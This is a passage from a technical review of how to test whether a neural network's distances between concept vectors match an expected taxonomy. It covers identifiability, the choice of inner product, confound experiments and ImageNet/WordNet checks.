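2. Write down the vector method, layer, distance, expected matrix and tolerance for mismatches. Set some concepts aside for the final test if any of these choices need exploration.
3. Compute cross-validated distances from separate sets of images, and check whether a few units dominate them.
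4. Run the whole analysis once on random numbers in place of the activations.
5. Compute the whole-matrix score and its p-value by shuffling labels, within families where both matrices have family structure. Repeat any search over layers or methods inside each shuffle.
6. Compute the score again with input similarity and any suspected spurious feature held constant, and report both versions.
7. Bootstrap the concepts to estimate how far the score depends on the selection.
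8. Check each concept's nearest neighbours, then test individual pairs by resampling images, with a correction for the number of pairs. Confirm any mismatch on images that played no part in finding it.

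## What distances can show in principle

Larger samples and better estimators give more precise estimates of the distances between concepts in a network, but even exact distances can't settle whether the network is sound. Networks with identical outputs can have different distances, so a sound network may fail the test. Some faults also leave all the distances correct, so a faulty network may pass.

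### The same outputs with different distances

Suppose a layer has two units, and two concepts have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles and so have a cosine of 0. Changing the layer's weights so that every activation (x, y) becomes (x + y, y) leaves the first vector at (1, 0) but moves the second to (1, 1), which raises the cosine to about 0.71. If the next layer starts by multiplying its input by a weight matrix, a matching change to that matrix undoes the effect of the first change, and every output of the network stays the same.

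Comparing only the order of the distances doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose there is a third concept at (−2, 1). Before the change, the concept at (0, 1) has a cosine of 0.45 with the third concept and 0 with the first. Afterwards the cosines are 0 and 0.71, so its nearest neighbour changes from the third concept to the first.

Two concepts can therefore have a high cosine without the network confusing them. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives the example of "cat" and "happy", whose vectors are not at right angles but which suitable probes recover perfectly. In the two-unit example after the change, a probe with weights (1, −1) gives 1 for the first concept and 0 for the second, and a probe with weights (0, 1) does the reverse. The cosine between these probes is −0.71, so a researcher would find the concepts far apart when using probe weights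 as concept vectors, but close together when using averaged activations.

When each unit's value passes through a nonlinear function, the next layer can't undo an arbitrary mixture of units, so there are fewer ways to change the distances between concepts without changing the output. But many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative values and leave positive ones unchanged, and these units can still be rescaled. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 doesn't change the output. Scaling up the first of two units this way moves concepts at (2, 1) and (1, 2) to (20, 1) and (10, 2), and raises their cosine similarity from 0.80 to 0.99.

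The freedom also depends on where in the network the researcher takes the vectors. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that the attention mechanism in language models multiplies "query" vectors by "key" vectors. Applying any invertible map to the queries and a compensating map to the keys leaves these products unchanged but can alter every cosine between keys. This does not affect the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to, so angles are safer to measure there.

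One reply is that the distances are facts about the particular network that training produced. Yao and colleagues accept this but add that anyone who attributes the geometry to more than a single training run must show that it is stable across runs. For a consistency test, this means training the model several times where possible. A mismatch that appears in only one of several equally accurate networks may be an accident of that network's geometry.

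### Choosing an inner product

Angles depend on an inner product, a rule for multiplying two vectors to get a number. The ordinary rule adds up the products of matching entries, but there are infinitely many others. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) shows that training a language model doesn't determine which one to use. The model turns a text into a vector λ, has a vector γ(y) for each possible next word y, and gives each word a probability proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)). For any invertible matrix A, replacing γ with Aγ and λ with (Aᵀ)⁻¹λ leaves every probability unchanged, and the training objective depends only on the probabilities.

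They propose choosing an inner product that puts concepts at right angles if the concepts can vary independently. Language and sex can, as "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" show. A change from English to French and one from English to Russian can't. Assuming that such concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, they arrive at a "causal inner product":

$$\langle a, b\rangle = a^\top \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\, b$$

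where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the word vectors. If A changes all the word vectors, it changes their covariance to match, and the two effects cancel. The cosine between two word-based concepts is then the same in every equivalent version of the model. The choice isn't fully determined, since in a space of d dimensions d numbers remain free, and Park and colleagues set them all to 1 for convenience. In the language model LLaMA-2, most pairs among 27 concepts came out nearly at right angles, while related concepts, such as different verb endings, were closer together.

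However, right angles are weak evidence. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argue that dividing out the covariance makes almost everything nearly orthogonal in a high-dimensional space. Under this inner product, they found words for joy scattered around zero on the sadness axis, although one would expect opposites to have negative values. They got similar results with random categories, including one that contained "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine", and with untrained word vectors.

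The groups of related concepts in LLaMA-2 are better evidence, but overlapping word lists may partly explain them. For example, "walks" minus "walk" and "walking" minus "walk" have a cosine similarity of 0.5 even if the three word vectors are equally long and at right angles to one another, because both differences subtract the same vector.

*Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) tested whether a version of the causal inner product helps map concept vectors from one language to another. Across 17 models and four language pairs, it beat ordinary alignment in 50.3% of comparisons. A control with the same eigenvalues but random directions beat ordinary alignment in 51.0%. The result gives no evidence that the causal inner product's own directions help, but the experiment had little chance of detecting a difference because neither method improved much on ordinary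 alignment.

Distances can also be based on the model's output. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the Fisher information metric, which measures a small change δ in the final activation h by its effect on the next-word probabilities:

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_h^2 = \mathrm{Var}_{y\sim p(\cdot\mid h)}\big(\gamma(y)\cdot\delta\big)$$

A change that does not affect any probability has length zero. This measure also stays the same across equivalent versions of the model, but it varies with h, so the distance between two concepts depends on the text they appear in. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) develops a related geometry for the final layer and leaves intermediate layers to future work, as do Park and colleagues. Researchers who test intermediate layers therefore have no established replacement for ordinary cosine similarity. They should choose the inner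 product in advance and check whether the result holds under another reasonable choice.

### What equal outputs guarantee

Identifiability theory is about how far a model's outputs determine its internal representations. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) starts from a known theorem about models that multiply a final representation by a vector for each output, as classifiers and language models do. If two such models give the same probabilities for every input, and their vectors span the whole space, an invertible linear map turns one model's final representations into the other's. This map preserves whatever a linear probe can read, but can change angles. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a related result that, under certain conditions, a linear property holds either in all models with the same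 outputs or in none.

Nearly equal outputs do not guarantee similar representations. Nielsen and colleagues construct pairs of classifiers that agree on the most likely class but arrange the classes in a different order. As the vectors for the classes grow longer, both classifiers become more confident. The other classes then have probabilities close to zero, so their arrangement hardly affects the output. In a simulation, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the two output distributions differ, fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average correlation between the classifiers' representations never rose above 0.001.

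Something similar happened with real images when Nielsen and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one network, the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in another between the automobiles and the horses. The first network better fits a taxonomy that groups vehicles together, yet the two had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18). These networks had only two units in the layer under comparison, which leaves little room to place ten classes sensibly, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary networks. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar representations. Identifiability is still an open problem for earlier layers.

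### When the distances are unique

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out all the ways a two-layer linear network can solve a task. The network multiplies its input x by a matrix W₁ to get a hidden vector, then multiplies that vector by W₂ to get the output. They describe four classes of solution, all with the lowest possible training error, and examine the similarity matrix of each, which holds the inner product of the hidden vectors for every pair of inputs.

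| Class of solution | What it also minimises | Similarity matrix |
|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | Almost any |
| Least-squares | Size of the combined map W₂W₁ | Almost any |
| Minimum representation norm | Size of the hidden vectors and of W₂ | Unique, reflects the targets |
| Minimum weight norm | Size of W₁ and W₂ | Unique, reflects inputs and targets |

In a task about items in a hierarchy, one general solution had hidden vectors that formed the shape of an elephant. In the solution with the minimum representation norm (the smallest sum of squared entries), items closer in the hierarchy had more similar vectors.

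The two-unit example shows why limiting the weights can determine the distances. Suppose the network only has to copy its two inputs to its outputs. The squared weights add up to 4 if each layer leaves the numbers unchanged, and to 6 if the first layer turns (x, y) into (x + y, y) and the second reverses this. Only rotations and reflections reach the minimum of 4, and these keep the cosine at 0.

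Braun and colleagues then moved networks at random among solutions with the same outputs and compared them using RSA. Scores involving the general or least-squares classes fluctuated, whether or not the networks computed the same function. Scores between solutions with unique matrices stayed constant because the training data fully determine those matrices. But the two unique matrices differ from each other, so two networks that compute the same function can still get an imperfect score.

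### Which solutions training favours

This freedom would matter less if training reliably found a solution with unique distances. Weight decay, a common penalty on squared weights, favours the minimum-weight-norm solution in a two-layer linear network. Braun and colleagues also prove that random weight noise favours the minimum-representation-norm solution. Neither input noise nor good performance on new data makes the distances unique.

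They found a similar pattern in a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units. When they trained it on handwritten digits from small initial weights, the distances between its hidden vectors reflected the digit classes. They then rearranged the hidden vectors of 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing any predicted class in the training set. So the distances in a nonlinear network can also change while its predicted classes stay the same, although ordinary training led to a sensible arrangement in this case.

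The strongest theoretical result concerns stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, which adjusts the weights using small random batches of examples. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, approximate SGD as minimising the ordinary loss ℓ plus a penalty on its gradient:

$$E[\ell] + \eta\, E\lVert\nabla \ell\rVert^2$$

where η is the learning rate. For deep linear networks, they prove that all the best solutions have the same hidden vectors up to rotation and scale, even in networks of different width and depth. Cosines are therefore the same as well. Almost none of the solutions that minimise the ordinary loss alone have this property. An experiment in *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025) agrees with the theorem. Two linear networks, trained separately on differently transformed images of digits,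 matched at every pair of layers.

The proof assumes linear layers and prediction errors that are independent of the input, and Ziyin and Chuang note that it fails if the errors depend on the input. It also describes the best solutions without showing that training reaches them. Weight decay and the gradient penalty favour different balances between layers, so the distances may depend on the training settings. For large nonlinear networks the evidence is only empirical, and Gröger and colleagues found similar neighbours across networks but not similar distances. Even if networks agree on distances, those distances could be wrong, since the networks may all have learned the same corner marker.

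### Symmetric stimuli

Some changes to the distances come from symmetry in the data. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, begin with directions on a circle, none of which is special. Four units have preferred directions 90 degrees apart, and each unit's response falls to zero at 90 degrees from its preferred direction. The whole set of preferred directions can be rotated by any angle φ, and a linear readout still recovers the direction perfectly.

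The test stimuli are the directions 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. If the units' preferred directions coincide with these, each stimulus activates one unit, and the cosine between the responses to any two stimuli is 0. If the units are turned by 45 degrees, each stimulus activates two units equally. Neighbouring stimuli share one of these units, so the cosine between their responses is 0.5. For a turn of φ degrees, it is sin φ cos φ. An expected matrix that puts neighbouring directions closer together than opposite ones matches the 45-degree arrangement perfectly. Its ordering can't be compared with that of the unturned arrangement, where all six distances are equal.

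With other stimuli, even the order of the similarities can change. For example, with directions of 0, 60 and 130 degrees and units at 0, 90, 180 and 270, the middle direction has a cosine of 0.50 with the first direction and 0.66 with the third, although the third is farther away. Rotating the units by 60 degrees leaves the first cosine at 0.50 and lowers the second to 0.34, which restores the correct order.

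The general proof covers any symmetry that leaves the distribution of stimuli unchanged, provided that the task and the measure of error also have that symmetry. Applying the symmetry to the network's encoding, with a matching change to the readout, leaves the average error unchanged. The similarity matrix stays the same only if the change to the encoding amounts to a rotation or reflection of the activation space, which is generally not guaranteed in nonlinear networks.

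More units reduce the effect. When each unit still responds to half the circle, the cosine varies by 0.5 with four units but by only about 0.004 with 40. But training can bring the effect back. In some simulations, noisy training or a penalty on activity effectively reduced 15 units to four. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also trained 1,000 networks to reproduce rotated images of a handwritten Japanese character. Among networks with 15 active units, the similarity between two views correlated at 0.76 with the angle of the units, while the reconstruction error was unrelated to that angle.

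Few lists of concepts have this kind of symmetry. No transformation turns whales into oaks and leaves the task unchanged, and even rotating photographs usually changes the task because the upright position is special. The result matters most for concepts that form a uniform ring, such as compass directions.

### Errors that leave the distances unchanged

A faulty network can pass when swapping two concepts leaves the expected matrix unchanged, as swapping the two lungs does in the five-concept example. Suppose a network has the same distances as the sound model but treats the left lung as the right, and so reports disease on the wrong side. It still scores 0.88, whichever way the researcher assigns the two lung labels to the vectors.

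Taxonomies have many more such exchanges. If eight species form a tree in which every branch splits evenly in two, 128 arrangements of the labels give the same expected matrix. Some only swap two sister species, but others swap whole branches, such as four birds with four fish.

Adding concepts can remove some of these symmetries. The liver lies mostly on the right side, below the right lung, so the two lungs should be at different distances from it. But no set of distances can distinguish a body from its mirror image. To rule out left-right errors in a medical model, a researcher has to check its outputs on scans where the correct side is known.

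In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised a related objection to Bertrand Russell's claim that we know the physical world only through its structure, meaning the pattern of relations among things. Newman replied that if the relations can be of any kind, every collection with enough members has that structure, because one can always define relations that produce it. Someone who knew only the structure would therefore know little more than how many things there are.

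Distances between concept vectors also depend on the choice of inner product. If no vector is a weighted sum of the others, a suitable inner product can put the distances between pairs in any order, because an invertible linear map can send the vectors to any other set of the same size with that property. A hundred concept vectors in a layer of 1,000 units will usually meet this condition. A researcher who chose the inner product after seeing the vectors could therefore make the distances in almost any such network match any taxonomy.

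Choosing the distance in advance and using labelled concepts answers part of Newman's objection, because a match is no longer guaranteed. But a label only records which images or words produced a vector. A vector labelled "heart" may depend on the marker in the corner of the scans, and the label doesn't show how later layers use the vector. In the network that swaps the lungs, both lung vectors can be labelled correctly, and the error comes from how the network uses them.

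## Experiments with known answers

Researchers who test a real network seldom know beforehand whether its world model is sound, so they can't tell whether the test result is correct. Several groups have therefore built the data or the network themselves, so that they know which features a network computes, or which of several networks produced a set of answers. They can then check whether comparing distances leads to the right conclusion.

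### Easy and hard features

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to compute two properties of a string of 32 binary digits. The easy property is the value of one digit. The hard property is whether the sum of four other digits is odd, which no linear function of the digits can compute. The remaining digits are noise. The two properties are independent, and each has its own output. The networks computed both perfectly on new strings.

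They then measured how much of the variation in the last hidden layer depends on each property. They used linear regression to predict the activations φ from the value of one property f, and computed the share of the variance that the prediction explains:

$$R_f^2 = 1 - \frac{E\,\lVert \phi - \hat\phi_f \rVert^2}{E\,\lVert \phi \rVert^2}$$

where φ has its mean subtracted. In an experiment of this kind in *Representation Biases*, a follow-up from 2025, the easy property explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%.

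The network used both properties. Lampinen and colleagues took the average difference between activations with and without a property, then added or subtracted multiples of it. This flipped the network's answer about that property for every string without changing its answer about the other, except when they made a very large change along the hard property's direction. The hard property needed a smaller change because its two groups of activations are closer together.

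Part of the gap comes from the order of learning. The networks learned the easy property almost at once, and its share kept growing while they learned the hard one. Training on the hard property first narrowed the gap but did not close it. A network can also compute a hard property in several ways. To check that exactly one of two digits is on, it can combine "at least one" with "not both", or "only the first" with "only the second". Each method leaves different intermediate results in the layer, and a regression on the final property misses them. Training on the hard property first and also counting every pattern of its inputs eliminated the gap.

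A property present in 10% of the training strings also explained less variance than an equally difficult one present in half of them. In transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, properties that came earlier in the output generally explained more variance.

The result of a consistency test can depend on how much variance each property explains. Suppose four concepts cover every combination of an easy and a hard property, the easy one explains ten times as much variance, and the two differences are at right angles. The squared distance between two concepts, in arbitrary units, is then 10 if they differ only in the easy property, 1 if they differ only in the hard one, and 11 if they differ in both. An expected matrix with 0 for pairs that share the easy property and 1 for all others has a whole-matrix score of 0.87. The equivalent matrix for the hard property scores 0,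 even though the network computes that property perfectly. If both properties explained the same amount of variance, both matrices would score 0.50. Holding the easy matrix constant raises the partial correlation for the hard one to 1, but a researcher can only do this after finding out which property dominates.

Lampinen and colleagues found the same problem when they used RSA to compare networks. They trained five copies of a network for each pair of properties. In some cases, networks that computed the same hard properties looked less similar to one another than to networks that computed only easy ones. Results were much the same with cosine distances as with Euclidean ones. A network that computed one easy and one hard property also looked very similar to a network that computed only the easy one.

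*Representation Biases* argues from these results that researchers may study only the features that are easiest to detect. Its extreme example is homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing with encrypted data without decrypting it. Each step of the computation is orderly, but the encrypted values are designed to hide their content from anyone who inspects them. The technique is too slow for many practical uses, which may hint at why trained networks use simpler formats.

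One objection is that the unequal shares reflect real differences between the two computations, so "bias" is the wrong word. The paper partly accepts this, but notes that a researcher who treats variance as a measure of importance still reaches a wrong conclusion. Ignoring variance is not a simple fix either, because only two dimensions of the layer affect the outputs. Interventions provide stronger evidence, but researchers usually intervene on features they found with methods that favour high variance.

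The network still uses the features with large shares, so a match on them is informative. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because the direction of the bias varies. In one experiment, image classifiers with connections that skip over layers represented shape most strongly, although they learned colour first. Classifiers without those connections represented colour most strongly. So researchers can't correct the distances by assuming that the easiest feature always has the largest share.

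### Confounds that imitate a taxonomy

Distances can also match when the features are different. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) calls this a mimic effect. In its simplest example, one system compares points by straight-line distance and the other by angle. Two clusters centred on (1, 8) and (8, 1) are far apart by both measures, with a distance of 9.9 and a cosine of 0.25, and the two systems produce closely matching matrices. If the clusters are centred on (1, 1) and (8, 8), the distance is still 9.9 but the cosine is 1, and the match largely disappears. The systems are the same in both cases, so the score depends on which points the researcher chose.

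They then produced the effect in image classifiers. They trained a normal network on CIFAR-10 and computed the distances between its ten classes. They added a single pixel to every image, in a position that depended on the image's class. They used a computer search to find ten positions whose distances from one another correlated at over 0.9 with the class distances in the normal network. A second network, trained on the marked images, classified marked images perfectly but was near chance on unmarked ones, so it relied on the pixel. The normal network did equally well on both.

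On marked images, the RSA score between these two networks was close to the score between two normal networks. The score was much lower when the distances between the chosen pixel positions were unrelated or negatively related to those in the normal network. The score was also low for all the pixel networks on unmarked images. The same method worked with recordings from macaques' inferior temporal cortex, a brain region involved in recognising objects. Networks that relied entirely on a small white patch matched the monkeys' brain activity as well as a network trained on ordinary photographs did.

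In those experiments, the researchers had to copy the other system's distances to choose the positions, but their last experiment used only a taxonomy. The images belonged to six categories, including human faces, animal bodies and natural objects. They placed the pixels for living things closer to one another than to those for inanimate things, and kept faces close to other faces. A network trained on these pixels matched recordings from human brains as well as a normally trained network did. The match was significantly weaker with randomly placed pixels.

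The spurious feature in this experiment itself had the structure of a taxonomy. A network that preserved the distances between pixels would therefore match a consistency test's expected matrix if that matrix were built from the same taxonomy, even if the network had learned nothing about animals. Real spurious features such as texture may have a similar structure, since images of related things tend to look alike.

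Dujmović and colleagues added the confounds to the images, and acknowledge that they haven't shown such confounds explain any published result. They don't reject RSA, but consider it riskiest for comparing two complex systems, such as a network and a brain, and recommend comparing a system with matrices built from explicit hypotheses. A consistency test does this, so the researcher knows which relation the expected matrix encodes. But the researcher can't tell from a match which property of the images produced it. Finding out requires changing the images, for example by removing a suspected marker and computing the score again.

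### Identifying the right model

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that ranks 24 measures of similarity between networks, including RSA, by how well they recover a known answer. It covers image, language and graph networks. In two of its six tests, the known answer is how much the networks differ in accuracy or in individual predictions. The authors acknowledge a weakness in these tests, which is that a difference in predictions may come from the final classifier and not from the representation below it.

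In the other four tests, the known answer comes from how the researchers trained the networks or from the order of the layers. In the test for spurious features, the researchers add an artificial shortcut to the training data. The shortcut always reveals the correct label for one group of networks, reveals it part of the time for others, and is random for another. A good measure should find networks more similar within a group than between groups. The test images carry random shortcuts, which removes the regular link between shortcut and class that produced the mimic effect. Researchers can check a consistency test the same way, by training some networks with a planted marker and some without, then seeing whether the score separates them.

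All these measures compare networks as they are. Many studies first adjust each network to fit the data, and Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested whether the true model still wins after this adjustment. They used 4.5 million human judgments in which people saw three photographs and chose the odd one out. A network's activations for all the photographs form a table X, and the adjustment is a matrix W of fitted weights. The similarities are then

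$$S = X W W^\top X^\top$$

The network's predicted choice is the picture outside the most similar pair. For pictures a, b and c, the probability of choosing a is

$$p(a) = \frac{e^{S_{bc}/T}}{e^{S_{ab}/T} + e^{S_{ac}/T} + e^{S_{bc}/T}}$$

where T sets how random the choices are. Fitting W amounts to choosing an inner product after seeing the answers.

Avitan and Golan fitted 20 vision models to the human judgments and set T so that each model's choices were as variable as people's. One model then generated artificial judgments, and all 20 were reset and used to predict them. The model that had generated the judgments should predict new ones best. Each model served as the generator 30 times, which gave 600 such tests for every size of dataset.

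| Artificial judgments used for fitting | Candidate models | True model came first |
|---|---|---|
| A few thousand | 20 | Under 20% |
| About 100,000 | 20 | Under 50% |
| 4.2 million | 20 | Under 80% |
| 4.2 million | 30 | About 70% |

The method did better than the 5% success rate of guessing among 20 models, but it often picked the wrong model even with millions of judgments. The errors were systematic. Four models ranked below second place on average for judgments they had generated themselves, while one version of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, often ranked first for judgments other models had generated. Giving every model the same number of fitted weights didn't help. Models whose distances had changed most in the original fit to human judgments were harder to identify, which suggests that the fit removed some of what distinguished them.

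Less flexible fits identified the true model more often but predicted human judgments less well. A consistency test with a fixed layer and cosine distance fits no weights, so the figures in the table don't apply to it. They are a reason for caution when training an adjustment to make the distances match a taxonomy. The true model was also always among Avitan and Golan's candidates, an advantage researchers lack in practice.

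The simulation is easy to adapt. A researcher who wants to know whether a network follows anatomy or co-occurrence can generate noisy distance matrices from each hypothesis and run the planned analysis on them. If the analysis often picks the wrong hypothesis when the answer is known, it can't determine which one a real network follows.

### Concept frustration

A mismatch may also arise because the researcher's list of concepts is incomplete. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) studies cases in which an unlabelled concept's links to two known concepts contradict the link between those two. The name comes from physics, where a triangle of magnets is "frustrated" if each has to point the opposite way from both of the others, which is impossible.

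The method trains three models on the same activations. A concept bottleneck model predicts the known concepts and bases its final answer only on them, and its weights for each concept serve as the concept vector q. A sparse autoencoder provides candidate directions d for unlabelled concepts. An ordinary classifier with one hidden layer shows which directions affect the task. Two known concepts r and l and a candidate j are frustrated if

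$$\operatorname{sign}\big(\cos(q_r,q_l)\big) \neq \operatorname{sign}\big(\cos(q_r,d_j)\,\cos(q_l,d_j)\big)$$

If the hidden concept is similar to both known concepts, or opposed to both, the product is positive and the rule predicts that the known concepts are similar. If the hidden concept is similar to one and opposed to the other, the rule predicts that the known concepts are opposed.

A coherent model can break this rule. If the hidden concept has a cosine of −0.3 with both known concepts, their cosine with each other can be anything from −0.82 to 1. Its sign is certain only when the squares of the two cosines with the hidden concept add up to more than 1. Frustration therefore indicates tension between concepts, not a logical contradiction.

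The score for a pair of known concepts is the largest value of |cos(q_r, d_j) cos(q_l, d_j)| among the directions that break the rule, or 0 if none does. The overall score is the average over all pairs. It can't exceed 0.5 because of the limits on the three cosines.

The cosines use an inner product weighted by the task:

$$\langle a,b\rangle = a^\top \bar F\, b, \qquad \bar F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i)\, g_i g_i^\top$$

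For input i, p is the classifier's probability of a "yes", and g is the gradient of its log-odds, which points in the direction that raises p fastest. The average is of the Fisher metric and covers only inputs with p between 0.2 and 0.8, where the classifier is unsure. If the classifier were linear, g would be the same for every input, all cosines would be 1 or −1, and no triplet could break the rule. So the score depends on the classifier being sensitive to different directions for different inputs.

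The main illustration is a traveller who believes the Earth is flat. The traveller knows two concepts, the distance to the North Pole and the distance to the South Pole, and expects one to grow as the other shrinks. The hidden concept is depth below the surface. On a round Earth of radius 1, at depth d and at an angle θ from the North Pole, the distances along the sphere at that depth are

$$C_1 = (1-d)\,\theta, \qquad C_2 = (1-d)(\pi-\theta)$$

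At the equator, both distances are 1.57 at the surface and 0.79 halfway to the centre. Depth is therefore negatively related to both, so by the rule, the two distances should rise and fall together. But at any one depth, one rises as the other falls, because their sum is fixed at π(1 − d). On a flat Earth, going deeper changes neither distance, so there should be no frustration.

Parisini and colleagues simulated each geometry 50 times. They mixed the three concepts at random into 64 noisy activations and trained models to predict whether a treasure lay within a certain distance. The task-weighted score averaged 0.198 for the round Earth and 0.126 for the flat one, a significant difference (p = 0.0054 in the main text, 0.0059 in the supplement). The ordinary Euclidean version averaged 0.045 for the round Earth and 0.049 for the flat one, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.118).

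The flat Earth's score of 0.126 is a problem because that geometry has no built-in conflict. The score is the worst case among 60 autoencoder directions, so some frustration is likely to appear by chance, and a score above zero means little without a control. The researchers also chose the range of p from five options because it separated these two geometries most clearly. The difference was in the same direction for all five, and multiplying the p-value by five to correct for this choice still leaves it at about 0.03.

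It is also unclear whether the score detected the conflict in the story. The two distances oppose each other only at a fixed depth. Over the simulation's full range of depths, the formulas imply correlations of about 0.14 between the two distances and −0.75 between each distance and depth. These signs are consistent with the rule.

Results were similarly mixed on a larger set of 600 artificial datasets. The average task-weighted score was 0.037 when hidden concepts opposed the links between known ones, 0.028 when they reinforced those links, and 0.016 when they were independent. Opposition therefore raised the score more than reinforcement did, but both raised it above the score for independent concepts.

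Bottleneck models were right 70%, 72% and 78% of the time in these three conditions, while ordinary classifiers reached about 94% in all of them. Parisini and colleagues derive the best accuracy possible from the known concepts alone:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac12 + \frac1\pi \arctan\sqrt{\frac{s}{n}}$$

where s is the variance in the task that the known concepts can predict and n is the rest. Links to hidden concepts should usually increase s, because the known concepts then carry information about the hidden ones, and n stays the same. The formula therefore doesn't explain why linked concepts led to lower accuracy than independent ones. The bottleneck models also predicted the known concepts much less accurately in the linked conditions, so difficulty in training is a more likely cause.

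The language experiment used 28,000 news headlines, some of them sarcastic. Positive and negative sentiment were negatively related to each other, while the intensity of sentiment was positively related to both. The vision experiment used 887 photographs of gulls and terns. White upperparts and a gull-like shape tended to occur together, but a solid wing pattern was positively related to white upperparts and negatively related to a gull-like shape. In each experiment, the researchers trained one bottleneck model without the third concept (sentiment intensity or solid wing pattern) and another with it.

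| Frustration between the two known concepts | Third concept unlabelled | Third concept labelled | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines, task-weighted | 0.045 | 0.005 | 0.049 |
| Headlines, Euclidean | 0.0010 | 0.0013 | 0.49 |
| Birds, task-weighted | 0.068 | 0.006 | 0.049 |
| Birds, Euclidean | 0.0072 | 0.0070 | 0.56 |

Labelling the third concept thus reduced the task-weighted score. Accuracy rose from 73% to 81% for headlines and from 64% to 76% for birds, though neither gain was significant. The p-values of 0.049 are weak evidence because the test treats the ten rounds of cross-validation as independent, although their training sets largely overlap.

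In a consistency test, a mismatch on a pair of concepts can indicate that the expected matrix is missing another concept. Before concluding that the network is wrong about the pair, a researcher can look for a third concept that affects both, label it, and see whether the mismatch shrinks.

### False passes and false alarms

The experiments produced both false passes, where a network scores well but lacks the relation or feature the researcher credits it with, and false alarms, where a network scores badly but has it. A different check exposes each kind of error.

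| Known truth | Misleading result | Error | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks compute the same hard properties | Their distances differ | False alarm | Test the outputs for each property |
| One network relies on a pixel, the other on the objects | Their distances match | False pass | Remove the pixel |
| One model generated the judgments | Another fits them better | False pass for the other model | Simulate with known generators |
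| Depth is unrelated to either distance on a flat Earth | Frustration is above zero | False alarm | Compare with a control |

Comparisons between networks suggest that false alarms are common. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) measured how often two networks with similar representations performed a task equally well. The probability of equal performance approached 1 as similarity approached its maximum on the paper's own measure, but networks with low similarity also often performed equally well.

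The first of these findings is compatible with the pixel experiment, because both networks there classified the marked images correctly. Two networks can perform equally well on one set of images without using the same features. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* reports a similar problem with mechanisms, where standard measures can't distinguish networks that share circuits from networks whose combined outputs merely look the same. A consistency test on the marked images alone would also miss such differences, and the pixel network's failure appeared only on images without the pixel.

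## Image classifiers checked against a taxonomy

In the pixel experiment, a network matched a taxonomy without using the objects in the pictures. Researchers who study ordinary image classifiers mostly use a taxonomy to look for classes that the network treats as similar but the taxonomy places far apart. They then check whether a spurious feature links those classes.

Most of this work uses ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Each class corresponds to an entry in WordNet, a database of English words that records which things are kinds of other things. For example, a Pembroke corgi is a kind of corgi, and a corgi is a kind of dog. A researcher can therefore fill in the expected matrix for an ImageNet classifier without further labelling.

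### Extreme-Activation distance

The approach goes back to two methods from 2022 and 2023. Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022), in *DORA*, introduced Extreme-Activation distance, which measures whether the images that most strongly activate one unit also activate another. In a classifier, the units can be the outputs, one for each class. The calculation has four steps:

1. Run a set of images through the network, and rescale each unit's activations to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
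2. Divide the images into blocks. From each block, take the image that activates unit i most, and do the same for unit j.
3. Average both units' activations over i's images, and then over j's images. Each average gives a pair of numbers.
4. Compute the distance from the angle between the two pairs.

If μ with subscript j and superscript i is the average activation of unit j on unit i's images, then

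$$r_{ij} = (\mu_i^i,\ \mu_j^i), \qquad r_{ji} = (\mu_i^j,\ \mu_j^j), \qquad d(i,j) = \sqrt{\frac{1-\cos(r_{ij},r_{ji})}{2}}$$

If each unit averages 6 on its own images and 0 on the other unit's, the pairs are (6, 0) and (0, 6). These are at right angles, so the distance is 0.71. If each unit instead averages 3 on the other's images, the cosine is 0.8 and the distance falls to 0.32. A distance above 0.71 means the images for one unit tend to suppress the other unit.

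Taking one image from each block makes the result less dependent on a single extreme image. In ResNet18, for example, the image that most activates the "Siberian husky" output shows several dogs pulling a sled and belongs to the class "dogsled".

There are two variants. The layer-wise version records the average activation of every unit in the layer, so each unit gets a long list of numbers instead of a pair. That list is an averaged concept vector, except that the network's activations select the images. The synthetic version starts from random noise and adjusts the image step by step until the unit responds strongly. It needs no photographs, which helps when the training data are secret. For example, one unit in CLIP appears to respond to *Star Wars*, but ImageNet has no *Star Wars* pictures, so the ImageNet photographs that activate the unit most give the wrong idea of what it detects.

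### Agreement with WordNet and planted digits

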